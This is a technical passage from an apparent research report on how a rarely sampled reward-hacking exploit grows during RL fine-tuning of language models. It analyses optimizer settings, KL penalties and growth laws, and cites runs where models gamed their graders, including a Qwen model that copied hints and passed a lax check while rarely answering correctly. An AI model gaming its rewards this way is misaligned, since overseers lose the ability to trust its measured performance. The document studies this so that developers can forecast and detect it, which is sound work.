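An exploit is likely to trigger gradient clipping. The gradient of a token's log-probability with respect to its own logit is 1 − p, where p is the token's probability. This is 0.01 for a token at 0.99 and almost 1 for a token at 1 in 10,000, so the exploit's deciding token can account for much of its rollout's gradient. Suppose ordinary steps have a gradient norm of 0.5 and the step with the exploit has a norm of 4. With a threshold of 1, clipping leaves the ordinary gradients unchanged but cuts the exploit step's gradient to a quarter of its size. If every step exceeds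 the threshold, clipping scales every gradient to a norm of 1, and the exploit loses only the advantage of being in a larger step.

### Adam

Nearly all training software then hands the gradient to Adam or a close variant, an optimizer that Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, designed to take steps of a predictable size. For each weight, Adam keeps a running average of recent gradients, m, and a running average of their squares, v. With the default settings, each new gradient g changes them as follows:

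m ← 0.9·m + 0.1·g

v ← 0.999·v + 0.001·g²

change in weight = α · m̂ / (√v̂ + 10⁻⁸)

α is the learning rate, and m̂ and v̂ are m and v corrected for starting at zero. The step's sign depends on whether the software maximizes or minimizes. Multiplying every gradient by 100 multiplies both m̂ and √v̂ by 100, so the step doesn't change.

We can see the effect on a rare exploit by following a single weight.

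| Gradient on the weight | Total of the signal | Resulting change under Adam |
|---|---|---|
| 1 at each of 100 steps | 100 | 100α |
| 0.01 at each of 100 steps | 1 | 100α |
| 0 for 99 steps, then 1 at step 100 | 1 | about 10α |
| Random +1 or −1 at each step, plus an extra 1 at one step | 1 | about 1α from the extra 1 |
| Random +1 or −1 at each step, plus 0.01 at each of 100 steps | 1 | about 1α from the 0.01s |

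Without Adam, the last four signals would have the same effect. With Adam, a weak signal that appears at every step moves a quiet weight as far as a signal 100 times stronger, and ten times as far as one spike with the same total. In the third row, the weight moves over a few dozen steps because m fades by only 10% per step. An exploit can therefore keep getting more likely for several steps after it appears, even if no later rollout contains it. Kingma and Ba show that the step at the spike cannot exceed about 3.2α, even after a long run of zero gradients.

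The last two rows are closer to most real runs, where thousands of other rollouts add gradient to the same weights. Adam then gives a steady weak signal no advantage over a spike, and the exploit's effect depends on the size of its gradient relative to the usual noise. The quiet rows better fit a very hard environment. If every rollout fails in almost every group, the group with the exploit supplies most of the gradient Adam has received, and the resulting step is large however small the reward.

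Without advantage normalization, a reward gap of 2 gives an exploit twice the advantage that a gap of 1 does. But Adam cancels the effect of doubling all rewards. Dividing advantages by their standard deviation therefore increases the update toward an exploit only to the extent that it increases the exploit's gradient relative to the others. The cancellation is incomplete if the run also uses gradient-norm clipping or a KL penalty, because both depend on the gradient's absolute size.

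### The learning rate

The learning rate multiplies every Adam step, so the push per occurrence, g, is roughly proportional to it. Yu and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues both use 10⁻⁶, and Mroueh used 5 × 10⁻⁶ for a much smaller model. Because g also depends on how strongly the model's weights affect the exploit's log-odds, a developer can't calculate it from the learning rate alone and has to measure it in a comparable run.

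Many runs increase the learning rate gradually at the start. Yu and colleagues raised it over the first 20 steps, so an exploit sampled at step 5 would be reinforced at about a quarter of the full learning rate. In the running example, the first exploit has about a 40% chance of appearing within the first 20 steps.

*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) tested how such settings change the number of groups with a success that a run needs before it learns. It compared 13 setups, with 70 runs each, on small models with up to 85 million parameters. The setups included learning rates two and four times lower and higher, no gradient-norm clipping, and plain gradient descent instead of Adam. In every setup, the number of groups with a success predicted the outcome better than the number of problems or attempts did. The relationship had the same slope in ten setups but was flatter with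 plain gradient descent. A fit to the other setups predicted the results for higher learning rates and for no clipping, but not for lower learning rates. It is therefore risky to apply an estimate of g from one run to a run with a much lower learning rate.

### The KL penalty

The KL penalty is the only one of these limits that remembers where the model started. It subtracts β·KL from the objective, where KL is the average, over the model's own responses, of ln(π/π_ref), and π_ref is the starting model. The cheapest way to raise a behavior from base rate p0 to p is to scale all the responses that show it by the same factor, and the others by another. The divergence is then

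KL = p·ln(p/p0) + (1 − p)·ln((1 − p)/(1 − p0))

At p = 1, the KL divergence is ln(1/p0), which is 9.2 for a base rate of 1 in 10,000. At the same base rate, it is only 0.04 when the exploit reaches 1% of rollouts and 3.9 when it reaches half.

Whether the penalty stops the exploit depends on how its cost compares with the reward. Suppose the exploit earns R more than everything else, and write Δ for the rise in its log-odds since the start. Differentiating R·p − β·KL with respect to the log-odds gives

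p(1 − p)·(R − β·Δ)

The penalty doesn't weaken the first push, because Δ starts at zero. It then weakens the push steadily as Δ grows, until it cancels the push at Δ = R/β. With R = 1 and β = 0.04, the value in the original GRPO paper, the penalty has cancelled only 37% of the reward by the time the exploit is dominant. With R = 1, the exploit stays below one half only if β is above 1/9.2, or about 0.11. With a bonus of 0.01 and β = 0.04, the penalty stops the rise at 0.25 in log-odds, when the behavior is only 28% more common than at the start.

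Dividing advantages by the group's standard deviation removes this protection, because the small bonus then gets the same advantage as a full reward. For groups of 16, the division also raises the β needed to keep any exploit below one half from about 0.11 to about 0.2.

### Mroueh's recursion

Mroueh studied the combination of normalization and a KL penalty on one prompt, assuming no ratio clip and an update that fully maximizes the objective at each iteration. In log-odds, the success probability p then follows

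log-odds(p_n) = log-odds(p_ref) + 1 / ( β·√(p_{n−1}(1 − p_{n−1}) + 10⁻⁵) )

where p_ref is the starting success probability. If the sequence settles, it settles above p_ref. The added term comes from the large-group formula, so it is far too big for a rare exploit. In a group of 16 it is closer to 3.87/β. The table applies both versions to an exploit that starts at 1 in 10,000 and is the only way to earn reward.

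| Penalty β | After one iteration, Mroueh's formula | After one iteration, groups of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | about 100% | about 100% |
| 5 | 99.995% | 1 in 4,600 |

Both versions predict that the exploit takes over under the weak penalty, but they disagree completely under the strong one, where only the group-based figure is credible. The original formula also gives an odd result at β = 5. The probability of a behavior that starts at 1 in 1,000 jumps to 35%, drops to 0.15%, rises to 14% and keeps oscillating, even though a behavior ten times rarer goes straight to almost 100%.

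The recursion describes where training would end up, and real updates move toward that point in many small steps. Mroueh trained a 0.5-billion-parameter model on grade-school math with β = 0.1, and its average success rate rose from 21% to 37.5%, far short of 100%. The success rate quickly reached 100% on some questions and oscillated on others. It barely changed on questions that the starting model never solved in 50 attempts.

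### How much the penalty helps in practice

Many developers have dropped the KL penalty. Yu and colleagues left it out because a model learning long reasoning has to move far from its starting point, and Ge and colleagues cite studies in which removing it sped up training and improved results. Weak penalties also do little to prevent instability. In the single-update runs of Zhang and colleagues, reward still fell to zero around step 900 with a penalty of β = 0.001.

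The limited evidence on reward hacks is consistent with this. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) trained models in simulated rule systems with loopholes and found that a KL penalty changed their behavior only marginally. In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, a penalty of β = 1, far above common values, raised the number of successful groups needed. With both the penalty and division by the standard deviation, the number was about the same as with neither, as we would expect if the division makes the reward term larger relative to the penalty.

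A strong KL penalty can also preserve an exploit. In one setting in *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), training made hacks a smaller share of rewarded answers than they were in the starting model. Raising the penalty coefficient β to 0.3 brought that share back to the starting level and cut accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%.

| Setting | Effect on a rare exploit | How sure |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio clip, one update per step | None | Certain, since every ratio is 1 |
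| Ratio clip at 0.2, repeated passes over the same rollouts | Slows growth to roughly 20% per step for each deciding token | Sure of the direction, less of the size, because the limit is soft |
| Upper limit raised to 0.28 | Allows roughly 28% per step | Sure of the arithmetic, but few tests with exploits |
| Gradient-norm clipping | Shrinks the push when the exploit makes the gradient unusually large | Likely, but depends on the other gradients |
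| Adam | Cancels changes that scale every reward; damps a lone spike on a quiet weight | Sure for one weight, uncertain for a whole model |
| Higher learning rate | Larger push per occurrence | Sure of the direction; proportional only for small updates |
| KL penalty, β up to 0.04 | Barely slows an exploit worth a full reward; stops a tiny bonus if the software doesn't normalize | Fairly sure, from the formula and a few runs |
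| KL penalty, β around 1 | Holds the exploit near 1 in 3,700 without normalization, or 1 in 220 with it (groups of 16) | Sure in the one-prompt model, little tested in language models |

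## Projecting the growth from rare to dominant

An exploit with frequency p occurs pN times on average in a step with N rollouts. Each occurrence raises its log-odds by g, so the log-odds rise by about pNg per step. If g stays constant, growth speeds up as p rises. But g may also change with p, in a way that depends on the training method. Depending on the assumption about g, the forecast for the running example ranges from about 120 steps to about 800.

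### Three growth laws

Consider a policy with two outcomes, the exploit with probability p and everything else with probability 1 − p. One adjustable number, the log-odds ℓ = ln(p/(1 − p)), controls the policy, as in Bay and Yearick's model. The exploit earns D more reward than everything else, h is the learning rate, and time t counts steps. A small change in ℓ changes p by p(1 − p) times as much, so

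dp/dt = p(1 − p) · dℓ/dt

whatever the training method. The methods differ in dℓ/dt.

Plain gradient ascent moves ℓ by h times the slope of the expected reward. The expected reward is pD plus a constant, and its slope with respect to ℓ is D·p(1 − p). This gives the plain-gradient law:

dp/dt = hD · p²(1 − p)²

Integrating from p0 to one half gives the time to dominance:

time = (1/hD) · [1/p0 − 1/(1 − p0) + 2 ln((1 − p0)/p0)] ≈ 1/(hD·p0)

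The second law applies when the software divides advantages by their standard deviation and the groups are large. By Mroueh's formulas, each exploit then has an advantage of √((1 − p)/p) and each failure −√(p/(1 − p)). Raising ℓ by a small amount raises the log-probability of the exploit by 1 − p times that amount and lowers the log-probability of everything else by p times it. Averaging over both outcomes gives dℓ/dt = h·√(p(1 − p)), and so the normalized law:

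dp/dt = h · (p(1 − p))^1.5

The reward gap D has cancelled, and the time to dominance is about 2/(h√p0).

The third law comes from the natural gradient, a method that rescales the ordinary gradient so that a step of a given size changes the policy's behavior by a given amount, wherever the policy starts. In this model the rescaling divides the slope by p(1 − p), which leaves dℓ/dt = hD. The log-odds then rise at the same speed at every p, so we call this the constant-growth law:

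dp/dt = hD · p(1 − p)

The time to dominance is ln((1 − p0)/p0)/(hD).

| Base rate | Plain gradient (units of 1/hD) | Normalized, large groups (units of 1/h) | Constant growth (units of 1/hD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 108 | 20 | 4.6 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,013 | 63 | 6.9 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10,017 | 200 | 9.2 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 100,022 | 632 | 11.5 |

The times can be compared only within a column, because a learning rate that suits one method may be far too high or too low for another. Making the exploit ten times rarer multiplies the time by ten under the plain-gradient law and by 3.2 under the normalized law, but adds only 2.3 units under the constant-growth law.

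The normalized law, like the large-group formula behind it, is inaccurate when the exploit is much rarer than one sample per group. With groups of 16 and an exploit far rarer than 1 in 16, the expected growth of the log-odds is h·p√15, which is 3.87 times the growth under the plain-gradient law. Starting from 1 in 10,000, the exploit then takes about 2,600 units of 1/h to become dominant, rather than the 200 that the normalized law predicts. In the running example, normalization therefore speeds up the growth, but the exploit still stays rare for most of that time, as it does under the plain gradient.

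In all three laws, a behavior with probability zero stays at zero, and Mroueh proved the same for GRPO's recursion. Mroueh's training run was consistent with this, but it sampled at a temperature of 0.1, so many answers that the model could give would rarely appear in the samples.

### Why a rare behavior waits

The plain-gradient law contains p twice. One factor converts log-odds into probability, because a given rise in log-odds multiplies any small probability by the same amount. This factor appears in every law and by itself produces exponential growth. The other factor comes from sampling. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) shows that the gradient for an action's score is proportional to the action's probability times its advantage. Normalization with large groups weakens this dependence from p to √p, and the natural gradient removes it.

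Because of the extra factor of p, most of the growth time falls in the early stages, when the exploit is hardest to see. The table shows how the time is divided as an exploit grows from 1 in 10,000 to one half.

| Stage | Plain gradient | Normalized, large groups | Constant growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 90% | 68% | 25% |
| 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 9% | 22% | 25% |
| 1 in 100 to one half | 1% | 10% | 50% |

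Under the plain-gradient law, each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so the first doubling takes half of the total time. By the time the exploit reaches 1 in 100, 99% of that time has passed.

We can see the same thing by counting occurrences. Suppose each occurrence raises the log-odds by a fixed g. After k occurrences, a rare exploit is e^(kg) times as common as at the start, so the mean wait for the next one is shorter by the same factor. Adding up the waits gives

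mean steps to dominance ≈ 1 / ( p0·N·(1 − e^(−g)) )

In the running example, the average wait for the first occurrence, 1/(p0·N), is 39 steps, and the average time to dominance can't be shorter than that however large g is. The average time to dominance is about 62 steps if g is 1, 215 if g is 0.2 and 800 if g is 0.05. For the average run to reach dominance by step 200, g must be at least about 0.22. For small g, the formula reduces to the plain-gradient law with Ng in place of hD.

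The same dependence on p makes plain policy gradients slow to undo what they have learned. In *Beyond the Policy Gradient Theorem for Efficient Policy Updates in Actor-Critic Algorithms*, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2022) rewarded one action of a two-action policy for n updates, then swapped the rewards and counted the updates needed to return to the starting policy. Plain policy gradients need at least n, because at any given probability the step has the same size in either direction. An exploit that reinforcement learning has already made rarer therefore returns no faster than it fell, given the same learning rate and reward gap.

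Laroche and Tachet des Combes also analyzed an update that trains the policy directly toward whichever action is currently best, as supervised fine-tuning would. With learning rate h, undoing n earlier updates takes at most 2 + (1/h)·ln(1 + 2hn) updates, or 55 when h is 0.1 and n is 1,000. But this method requires knowing which action is best, and there is no way to know that about an exploit the run has never sampled.

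### Can a sampled run follow the constant-growth law?

Some update rules avoid this wait. *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (2019) removes the extra factor of p, so the expected log-odds of each action grow in proportion to its advantage, however rarely the policy chooses it. The motivation comes from games, where an action that was bad can become the best one when the opponent changes, and plain softmax gradients are slow to bring it back.

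If an action appears with probability p and its expected growth must not depend on p, each occurrence must be weighted in proportion to 1/p. *Interpolating Between Softmax Policy Gradient and Neural Replicator Dynamics* (Morrill, Bowling and colleagues, 2022) shows that this weight cancels in the plain softmax gradient but not in the replicator version, whose updates therefore have higher variance. In the running example, the exploit appears in about one step in 39, so the update at that step would have to produce all the growth expected over 39 steps.

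Fast growth can also work against a rare exploit. *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* (2021) defines an algorithm's committal rate as how quickly an action's probability approaches 1 if the sampler draws only that action. The natural gradient with sampled actions commits so quickly that it has a nonzero chance of settling permanently on a worse action. If a run commits to its usual answers in the first few steps, the exploit may become too rare to sample.

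GRPO with Adam falls between the laws. Adam boosts weak, steady signals on weights that receive little other gradient, which resembles constant growth. But with 256 rollouts per step, most steps include the exploit's signal only when its rate is above roughly 1 in 250. Below that rate, the signal comes in isolated spikes.

### Slow escape with exact gradients

Growth can be slow even without sampling noise, when the algorithm computes the exact gradient. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) compares two starting points for a policy with three actions. When the actions start at probabilities of 5%, 1% and 94%, with the best action listed first, the policy is close to optimal after 100 iterations. When the first two probabilities are swapped, so that the best action starts at 1%, the policy takes more than 7,000 iterations to escape a bad solution.

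*Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape* (Mei and Osband, 2026) analyzes this example, in which the three actions earn rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1. At the bad starting point, the average reward is 0.149, so the best action has an advantage of 0.851 and the second-best 0.751. Each action's score rises in proportion to its probability times its advantage, which is 0.0085 for the best action and 0.0376 for the second-best. The second-best action's score therefore rises more than four times as fast, and that action takes over. The best action is then still rare and earns only 0.1 more than the usual behavior.

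For a while, the policy moves further into the trap because it still sometimes takes the worst action. This keeps the average reward below 0.9, so the dominant second-best action still has a small positive advantage. That advantage applies to nearly every sample, while the best action's larger advantage applies to few. Near the trap, the best action's probability grows only if it is at least four times as common as the worst one. Mei and Osband call this process self-trapping.

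Their remedy multiplies each action's contribution to the gradient by a gate between 0 and 1. The gate depends on the action's advantage times its surprisal, −ln π, so it nearly removes rare actions that do worse than average and keeps rare actions that do better. In the strictest version, only actions with positive advantage count. Mei and Osband prove that the time to escape is then at most

(4K/(Δ·ε)) · ln(π_dominant/π_best)

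where K is the number of actions, Δ is the reward gap between the best and the dominant action, ε is the starting probability of everything except the dominant action, and the two π's are starting probabilities. The bound holds near the trap and requires the best action to have at least 1/K of ε. In simulations with gaps from 0.5 down to 0.01, the escape time of plain gradients grew faster than in proportion to 1/Δ, while that of the gated method grew roughly in proportion.

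The logarithm makes the remedy's bound look like the constant-growth law, but the bound also has ε in its denominator, and in our two-outcome policy ε is the exploit's own base rate. With p0 at 1 in 10,000, the bound is about 737,000/Δ, far above the 10,000/Δ that plain gradients need. A direct comparison of the updates also shows that, with two outcomes, the gate leaves the growth of a rare exploit almost unchanged, because there is no worse third action to remove. The remedy removes the trap, but a behavior that the model rarely samples still takes a long time to grow.

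The proof also assumes that each situation has its own adjustable scores. Mei and Osband give a counterexample with shared weights, where one number sets the probability p of an action in two equally common situations. The action earns +10 in one and −100 in the other, so it is very harmful on average. Plain gradients drive p to zero. But the strictest gate discards the penalty for taking the harmful action and keeps only the smaller positive signals, so p settles at 1/11, or about 9%.

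Shared weights didn't cause this failure in their experiment with a neural network that classifies handwritten digits. They trained the network to answer with one wrong digit for between 1 and 10,000 steps, then rewarded correct answers for 10,000 steps. The final error rose steadily with the length of the pretraining under plain gradients but stayed flat with the gate.

The worst case takes far more than 7,000 iterations. In *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*, Li, Wei and colleagues (2021) constructed a problem with at most three actions in each situation. They gave the algorithm exact gradients and a starting policy that chose every action equally often. The situations form a chain, and in each one the probability of the correct action falls until the policy has nearly learned the situation two places earlier. The time to learn each situation is at least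 roughly the 1.5th power of the time for the one two places earlier. Ignoring constants, if one situation takes 1,000 iterations, the one two places later takes at least about 32,000, and the one four places later at least about 5.6 million. By contrast, the known bound for the natural gradient doesn't grow with the number of situations.

This construction is deliberately hard and has no shared weights, so its numbers don't transfer to a language model. But it shows that using more rollouts per step, which makes the gradient more exact, may not make growth fast. Slow early growth also isn't evidence that a rare exploit would lose in the end, since the correct actions in this construction do eventually win.

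### Six planted words

Prime Intellect directly tested how base rate affects the speed of growth by secretly rewarding a single word in stories about an ancient forest. Each of the six words had its own 100-step run of Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, with a learning rate of 10⁻⁴. The prompt set no other constraints, so the model had little else to optimize. We calculated the third and fifth columns below from the published rates and times.

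| Word | Base rate | Apparent count in 640 stories | Steps to 50% | Rise in log-odds per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | 0.16% | 1 | over 100 (47.7% at step 100) | 0.06 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 2 | 45 | 0.13 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 3 | 44 | 0.12 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 10 | 18 | 0.23 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 50 | 11 | 0.22 |
| Whisper | 83.59% | 535 | 0 | not applicable |

If the constant-growth law held throughout, the rate in the last column would be the same in every row. It is the same for "Forgotten" and "Midnight", but about half as high for "Ocean" and "Copper" and about a quarter as high for "Tuesday". We can compare the three laws by setting each one's speed so that "Forgotten" takes its observed 11 steps.

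| Word | Observed steps | Plain gradient | Normalized, large groups | Constant growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Midnight | 18 | 47 | 27 | 18 |
| Ocean | 44 | 147 | 51 | 24 |
| Copper | 45 | 218 | 62 | 26 |
| Tuesday (to 47.7%) | 100 | 430 | 88 | 28 |

The plain-gradient law predicts growth that is too slow by a factor of 2.6 to 4.8. The constant-growth law is right for "Midnight" but too fast by a factor of about 3.5 for "Tuesday". The normalized law comes closest, with errors of at most about 50%. This fit doesn't prove that normalization caused the pattern, because Adam can also weaken the dependence on p.

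Growth seems to slow when a word occurs less than once per step. At 128 rollouts per step, "Midnight" starts at two occurrences per step, "Ocean" at 0.6 and "Tuesday" at 0.2. But if words grew at the full rate above one occurrence per step, and at a rate proportional to their occurrences below that, "Tuesday" would need only about 40 steps, so something else must have slowed it.

Poor fit with the story may be part of the explanation. As the model learned to write "Tuesday", nine other tracked words changed their frequency by more than 5 percentage points. "Iron" rose by 20 points, while "crystal" and "lantern" became less common. Prime Intellect thinks the model moved from fairy tales to adventure stories, where a weekday fits better. Learning to write "copper" caused almost no such changes, because a forest story can easily contain a copper key. "Tuesday" was both the rarest word and the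 hardest to fit into the story, so the experiment can't separate the effect of rarity from the effect of poor fit.

Prime Intellect instead says that each doubling of the base rate saves 3 to 5 steps above about 1%, and that the relationship flattens below 1% because an early search phase takes up most of the time. Only two words support the first claim, since "Whisper" started above 50%, and the times for those two words agree with the constant-growth law. The second claim is hard to reconcile with the table, where going from "Copper" to "Tuesday" halves the base rate and adds more than 55 steps, the steepest change of all.

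"Tuesday" almost certainly grew more slowly than "Ocean". If it had grown as fast, at 0.12 per step, it would have had to start at about 1 in 180,000. The chance of seeing it even once in 640 stories would then have been about 0.4%, yet it apparently appeared once before training.

A second experiment by Prime Intellect, with "silver" as the planted word, shows the last stage of growth. The word stayed near zero for a while, then rose to about half of responses in roughly 20 steps. If "near zero" means 1%, its log-odds rose by about 0.23 per step, the same as for "Forgotten" and "Midnight". The variance of the hidden reward within groups peaked when the word was in 34% to 58% of responses. The variance of a yes-or-no reward is proportional to p(1 − p), which is largest when p, the fraction of responses with the word, is one half, so the variance peaks during the takeover rather than before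 it.

### Is there a rarity floor?

Prime Intellect concludes that rare hacks are "just slow", but tried no word rarer than "Tuesday". We can use the growth of "Tuesday" to estimate how long a word that starts at 1 in 10,000 would take to reach 50% in the same setup. It would take about 145 steps under the constant-growth law, 400 under the normalized law and 1,500 under the plain-gradient law, all longer than the run. At 128 rollouts per step, there is also a 28% chance that the word never appears in 100 steps.

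In practice, a behavior can therefore be too rare to be amplified in a run of fixed length, even if no base rate above zero is safe in a run of unlimited length. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives two examples. One grader favored a polite closing tone in instruction-following tasks, and another favored rigid formatting in answers to medical questions. Both behaviors were uncommon, and the model exploited neither bias within the standard training time. The paper suggests that much longer training would have led to exploitation, but this is a conjecture.

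Longer training doesn't always make an exploit more common. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) reports runs on an easy set of programming problems, where hacking grew slowly and ended at a lower rate than on harder ones. The researchers extended all of these runs from 400 to 800 steps to check whether they had stopped too soon, but hacking rates and performance barely changed. Under all three growth laws, any behavior with a fixed reward advantage eventually takes over, so the advantage in these runs must have shrunk or disappeared.

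### The running example

To estimate a number of training steps from these laws, we need a run with a known base rate and takeover time. The closest match is the 4-billion-parameter Qwen run behind the 0.09% base rate. It also used 256 rollouts per step in groups of 16, and hacking took off after 80 to 100 steps. We take 90 steps as its time to dominance and rescale to a base rate of 1 in 10,000.

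| Growth law | Steps to dominance | Exploit's frequency at step 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | about 800 | 1 in 7,500 |
| Normalized, large groups | about 270 | 1 in 700 |
| Constant growth | about 120 | over 99% |

The exploit becomes dominant by step 120 of the 200-step run under the constant-growth law, but the run ends before any noticeable growth under the plain-gradient law. The finite-group formula for groups of 16 gives about 790 steps, almost the same as the plain-gradient law.

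The 120-step figure is probably too low. Calibrated to the Qwen run, the constant-growth law has the exploit's log-odds rising by 0.078 per step. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, the exploit appears in only one step in 39, so to sustain that growth a single occurrence would have to raise the log-odds by 3, making the exploit about 20 times as common. The law also leaves out the wait for the first occurrence, which is about 35 steps longer on average than in the Qwen run. Adding those 35 steps brings the estimate to about 150.

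The 800-step figure may be too high because it assumes that every occurrence raises the log-odds by about 0.05 throughout the run. The planted words grew several times faster at low rates than their growth at high rates would predict under that assumption. If the Qwen run behaved like them, the best single guess is near the middle figure, and the 200-step run would more likely end with the exploit visible but still uncommon than with it dominant. If g is 0.05, the random timing of occurrences alone gives the time to dominance a standard deviation of about 130 steps.

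The 0.09% includes failed attempts, and the resulting calibration error could matter more than the choice of law. If a tenth of the attempts succeeded, the Qwen run started from a rewarded rate of about 1 in 11,000. An exploit that succeeds in 1 in 10,000 rollouts would then take 80 to 90 steps under any of the laws. The base rate in both runs should count only rewarded attempts.

### What would decide between the laws

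The most direct test is to measure g at a low rate. A developer can store a few rollouts that contain the exploit, reinforce one of them in a single update, and measure how much the log-probability of the others rises. The measurement should exclude the reinforced rollout because an update can raise the probability of its exact wording without making the exploit more likely in general. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, the plain-gradient law predicts a rise of about 0.05 and the constant-growth law about 3, so the two are easy to tell apart.

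A developer can also use logs from a completed run to help identify which growth law applies. An exploit's rise from 0.1% to 1% takes about 9.5 times as long as its rise from 1% to 10% under the plain-gradient law, 3 times as long under the normalized law, and equally long under the constant-growth law. At 256 rollouts per step and a rate of 0.1%, the exploit appears only once every four steps on average, so the developer would need to average several runs or score extra samples from the saved checkpoints to time the first rise.

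A third approach is to fit the growth from small runs instead of assuming a law. Deng and colleagues built a simulator that tracks how far the log-odds of hacking on each prompt have moved since the start. At each step, the sampled rollouts change this offset through two terms. One doesn't depend on the offset, as in the plain-gradient law. The other is proportional to the offset, so an exploit that has already grown can respond more strongly to each new occurrence. They fitted the size of both terms to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model and predicted when hacking would reach half of rollouts in eight setups with a 4-billion-parameter model.

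The predicted median was off by 11.3% on average. For comparison, Deng and colleagues also predicted the median of five real runs of each setup from five other real runs, and that prediction was off by 23.5% on average. One of the eight setups, with a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁵ instead of 7 × 10⁻⁵, had zero error for both methods. Probably none of its runs reached one half, so Deng and colleagues would have recorded the last step as the takeover time for all of them. Without that setup, the average errors are 12.9% and 26.9%.

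That setup is a rough check on the laws, which all make the time to dominance inversely proportional to the learning rate. They predict that a takeover at step 90 would move to step 210, and the 4-billion-parameter runs averaged 193 steps. But Deng and colleagues also found that a model with a higher initial hacking rate can take longer to reach a 50% hacking rate than one with a lower initial rate. No law based only on the base rate and the learning rate can reproduce that result. The reward gap D also has to vary, and it depends on how often the model earns the same reward without hacking.

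## Competition from the honest solution

The growth laws assume that every sample without the exploit fails. In most tasks the model also solves some prompts honestly, and each honest solution in a group raises the average reward that the exploit's reward must exceed.

### The advantage in a mixed group

Suppose a group of K rollouts contains one exploit and m honest solutions, which all earn 1, while the remaining K − m − 1 rollouts earn 0. The group's average reward is (m + 1)/K. Subtracting it and dividing by the standard deviation, as we did for the lone success, gives the exploit and each honest solution an advantage of

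√( (K − m − 1)/(m + 1) )

This is the square root of the ratio of failures to successes. Each failure gets −√((m + 1)/(K − m − 1)). The table shows the values for a group of 16.

| Honest solutions in the group | Exploit's advantage | Exploit's advantage, no division | Each failure's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.87 | 0.94 | −0.26 |
| 1 | 2.65 | 0.88 | −0.38 |
| 3 | 1.73 | 0.75 | −0.58 |
| 7 | 1.00 | 0.50 | −1.00 |
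| 14 | 0.26 | 0.06 | −3.87 |
| 15 | 0 | 0 | no failures |

One honest solution cuts the exploit's advantage by almost a third, and seven cut it to about a quarter.

Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2026) derive the same formula in *The Easy, the Hard, and the Learnable* and show its effect over a GRPO run with a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model. As accuracy rose, most advantages shrank toward zero, while failures became rarer and received large negative advantages. An exploit that first appears late in a successful run is therefore reinforced less than it would have been on the same prompts at the start.

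### Equal reward favors the commoner behavior

If the grader can't tell an exploit from an honest solution, each occurrence gets the same credit, but the commoner behavior collects more of it. Consider a policy with three outcomes, each with its own adjustable score: the exploit with probability p_H, the honest solution with probability p_G, and failure. Both kinds of success have an advantage of 1 − p_H − p_G, which the plain gradient again multiplies by the outcome's probability, so with learning rate h

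d/dt ln(p_H/p_G) = h · (p_H − p_G) · (1 − p_H − p_G)

The exploit becomes more common relative to the honest solution only if it is already the more common of the two. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this as a positive feedback loop, in which a small lead produces a larger update, which widens the lead.

Suppose the exploit starts at 1 in 10,000 and the honest solution at 20%. In this model the exploit rises briefly to 1 in 8,000, because training makes failures rarer, and then falls. By the time the honest solution reaches 99%, the exploit has fallen to about 1 in 40,000, even though each occurrence had a positive advantage.

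The natural gradient, which produced the constant-growth law, preserves the ratio between equally rewarded behaviors, as *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) points out. The exploit in our example would therefore stay 2,000 times rarer than the honest solution and level off at about 1 in 2,000 samples.

Two legitimate strategies can compete in the same way. In *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025), a model could solve problems by reasoning in natural language or in code. Natural-language reasoning was more accurate at the start and displaced code reasoning over the run. Because of this difference in accuracy, the result can't separate the effect of being common from the effect of being reliable.

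### When shared weights help the exploit

Responses in a language model share weights, so an exploit can gain on the honest solution even while it is the rarer of the two. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, derive the condition for this under exact plain gradients. Write q for the exploit's share of all rewarded responses. For exploits, honest solutions and failures, let s_H, s_G and s_N be the gradients of each class's log-probability, the directions in which the weights would move to make that class more likely. The share q grows exactly when

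(s_H − s_G) · (s_G − s_N) + q · ‖s_H − s_G‖² > 0

The term containing q, called hack bias, comes from the reward that exploits already earn and is never negative. The other term, leakage, is positive when the weight changes that turn failures into honest solutions also favor exploits over honest solutions. In the three-outcome policy above, leakage is −1 and hack bias is 2q, so the exploit's share grows only when it already exceeds one half.

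For a rare exploit, q is close to zero, so the sign of the leakage determines whether training amplifies the exploit. Leakage might be positive if, for example, training teaches the model to add a self-check to every program, because a small change can turn a self-check into a rewritten test function. We know of no measurement of leakage for an exploit as rare as 1 in 10,000.

Moya and colleagues tested simulated policies with shared features in which the exploit started at 10%, 30% or 50% of rewarded responses. At 50%, correctness fell throughout training. At 30%, it rose and then fell as the exploit's share grew, so an exploit can overtake the honest solution even when it starts in the minority. At 10%, correctness and reward both improved.

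They also trained a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to replace digits in a sequence by given rules. The grader checked only the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint in which only those two were correct, so copying the hint earned full reward. Before reinforcement learning, they fine-tuned the model on half correct answers and half copied hints. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the grader accepted 99.4% of the model's answers to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. Copying probably replaced applying the rules because it is a single habit that works on every prompt.

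### An easy prompt and a hard prompt

Suppose the model in the running example solves an easy prompt honestly 90% of the time and a hard prompt about once in a million attempts.

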